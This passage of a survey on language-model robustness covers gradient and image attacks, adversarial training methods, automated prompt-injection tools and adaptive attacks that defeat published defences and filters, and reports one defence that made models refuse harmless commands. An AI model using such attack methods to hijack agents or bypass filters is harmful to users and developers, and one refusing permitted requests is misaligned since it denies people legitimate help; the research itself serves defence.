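| LLaMA | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Vicuna looks robust here, but the attacks may have been too weak. To find out, the researchers built a test in which they knew a successful attack existed. They took fragments of Wikipedia text after which GPT-2 nearly always predicts the same token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They tried up to a million token sequences in front of each fragment and found some that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token instead. They then tested whether each attack could find any sequence with the same effect.

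ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Because both attacks miss most of the known solutions on GPT-2, their failure to find one on Vicuna doesn't show that none exists.

In the same study, the researchers also attacked models that accept images as well as text. Pixels can change by small amounts, so they could use ordinary PGD, starting from an image of random noise. The attack produced the chosen toxic text every time on all four models they tested. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA use Vicuna as their language model, so attacks on the same language model succeeded every time through images but at most 8% of the time through text. Preference training made almost no difference, as the average ℓ2 change was 2.71 for a version of Mini GPT-4 trained on human preferences and 2.51 for one trained only to follow instructions.

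The language model receives an image as embeddings that typed text may not be able to reproduce, so this result doesn't prove that a successful text attack exists. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would work on aligned models.

### Robustness and model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied whether larger models are more robust. They mostly turned language models into classifiers with two possible answers, which removes the need for a judge. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive and comparing the lengths of two words. The attacker added a short suffix, and the attack success rate counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the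 attack.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Size generally had less effect for Qwen2.5.

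Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which these models had received and the classifiers had not. But the developers of Qwen2.5 have not released its training data, and the published account of its training is incomplete, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trend comes from adversarial examples in training.

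Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training often lowers it in image models. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

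The models were trained only against suffixes, and how well their robustness carried over to other attacks depended on where the attacker's tokens went. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. This last experiment used a single training run per model, but the pattern matches the results for norm balls, where training on one set often gives little protection against another.

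The study also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. The attacker had the advantage at every model size tested, because when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate on spam by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. That depends on the trend continuing in much larger models and on attackers not finding a more efficient method than GCG.

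### Perturbing the embeddings

GCG is too slow to run on every example in a large training set. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the problem by choosing a different S. The adversary may move the embedding of each token in the prompt by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, so the inner search can use gradients as it does for images. Their method, CAT, has the objective

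minimise over θ: E[ −log p(y | x + δ\*) + log p(ŷ | x + δ\*) ] + E′[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

In the first average, x is a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer. δ\* is the perturbation in S that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. The second average, E′, covers ordinary conversations, with prompts x′ and answers y′. Without it, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, much as a small image classifier can minimise its robust loss by ignoring the image.

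The objective differs slightly from the min-max formula for images, because the adversary maximises the likelihood of one harmful answer instead of the loss that training minimises. The two aims usually favour the same perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed CAPO, which applies the IPO loss to perturbed prompts. IPO discourages large departures from the original model, so CAPO does not need to train on ordinary conversations.

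The search took ten gradient steps, with ε between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model to build one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 20. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests, using GCG and two attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. PAIR, one of the rewriting attacks, succeeded on 40% of requests against the model Zephyr trained with R2D2, and on 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. It still succeeded often against two other CAT models. All three attacks failed on every request against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, although with only 40 requests the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Fine-tuning one of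 the models in the same way but without perturbations did not make it more robust.

It is surprising that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks, because the text attacks lie mostly outside the S used in training. A ball of that size probably contains few embeddings of other tokens, if any, and a suffix lengthens the prompt, which shifting existing embeddings cannot do. The evidence that robustness carries over is experimental. Among differently trained versions of one model, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but other kinds of attack may not follow the same pattern.

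Later work tries to explain or improve this transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why embedding perturbations help against text attacks. MixAT trains on both embedding perturbations and text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

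Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the wording of the training requests can mislead an evaluation. Most of the harmful requests were commands. Models trained on them tended to refuse commands, including some harmless ones, but comply with harmful requests phrased as polite questions. Common benchmarks didn't reveal the excessive refusals because their questions weren't in the chat format used for real users' messages. In that format, the R2D2 model refused far more harmless requests than the CAT and CAPO models did.

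### Training on attacks found by automated search

The usual defence for agents is to collect working prompt injections with an automated tool, then train the agent to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a better defence. They compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked the same agents on 560 practice tasks. Against an agent based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

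The researchers then trained separate copies of the agent on each collection and tested them on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither tool had used. With reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. The table gives this worst-case rate, in per cent, for two agents and two training methods. In supervised training, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, a tool that He and colleagues developed.

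| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. The large gap between the two published tools is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, while the other three gaps are only one or two tasks, one of them in PISmith's favour. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's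 attacks are generally worse for training.

He and colleagues suggest that the collections differed in how much of S they covered. If there are ten ways to hijack an agent, 7,000 attacks that use two of them cover less of S than 4,000 attacks that use five. Rewarding a tool for success can lead it to repeat whatever works. Both published tools also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by the randomness of the output, so a reworded version of an old attack can count as variety.

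To measure coverage, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack works and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.2 for RL-Hammer and stagnated or declined early on for PISmith. It reached about 0.6 for PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for attacks that its current list of strategies can't explain.

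PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so its success could be due to the number of attacks, their coverage, or both. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that low coverage is the only cause of the gap. *AutoPI* (2026) also argues that tools should look for substantially different attacks, because developers use the results for both training and evaluation.

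The tools attacked only a frozen copy of the original agent, so this is not the full min-max procedure and can't find weaknesses that the training introduces.

Agents also need protection that doesn't stop them from working. An agent that reads an email with a hidden instruction must ignore the instruction and still use the rest, whereas a chatbot can refuse a harmful request. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the Llama agent's success on clean tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. The full PIPETTE method teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and rewards individual tokens as well as the outcome. With this method, the Llama agent completed 41.2% of clean tasks, and the Qwen3-4B agent completed 65.0%, up from 61.9% before training.

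### Defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have tested most published defences for language models on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose or adjusted an attack for each of 12 such defences. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Three of the defences involved training models on attack data. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% for a fixed set of injections and 96% for a search that used the model's responses to improve its attempts. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another defence against injections, and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. These results largely support Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about aligned text models, although the successful attacks searched directly in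 text without relying on gradients.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image models trained on fixed sets of attacks. They argue that the search for attacks has to run inside the training loop, and that even then the robustness covers only the kind of attack used in training. The detector DataSentinel, another of the 12, was trained with a min-max objective, but the attackers bypassed it in every case.

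In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers together succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automated judges were unreliable.

He and colleagues tested PIPETTE with searches of about 250 attempts per task, including one based on the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues. The table shows how often the genetic search hijacked each agent on the 40 difficult tasks.

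| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The two larger models improve substantially. Such figures depend heavily on the test, however. In the Llama row, Meta-SecAlign appears to hold up well, but it failed 96% of the time in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the defence. In PIPETTE's test, a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and the search rarely succeeded even on the unprotected Llama agent. That agent completes only 40% of ordinary tasks, so it may also fail at tasks the attacker sets. He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget.

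Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have not solved robustness even for small pixel changes, where the goal and the limits are clear, and they warn that another decade of work on language models may bring no meaningful progress. PIPETTE's results do suggest that defences can improve against a stated attack. But none of these training methods provides a certificate, and without an agreed S it's unclear what a certificate would have to cover.

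### Developers' figures

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a training procedure much closer to the min-max objective. OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection or jailbreak, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks, which addresses the same coverage problem as PIPETTE.

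OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues report three main results on injections hidden in outside material:

- GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition that were not part of the training.
- On stronger attacks and new kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89% in the best case.
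- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that human participants had written for the 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

The first figure comes from the same attacker that supplied the training data, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. But the test also left out protections in OpenAI's products that would make a real attack harder. The human-written attacks are a fixed set, written against earlier models. None of the three figures measures how GPT-5.6 would fare against skilled people attacking it directly.

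OpenAI's account describes the general method, but outsiders can't repeat the training or compute gradients through GPT-5.6. For many other commercial systems, even the general method is secret. Rando and colleagues add that developers often update such systems without notice, so two research groups may unknowingly test different versions. Outsiders then can't establish whether adversarial training produced a system's robustness, but they can still measure how the system behaves under attack. For example, Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor, a proprietary filter for detecting attacks, more than 90% of the time without knowing how Google had trained it.
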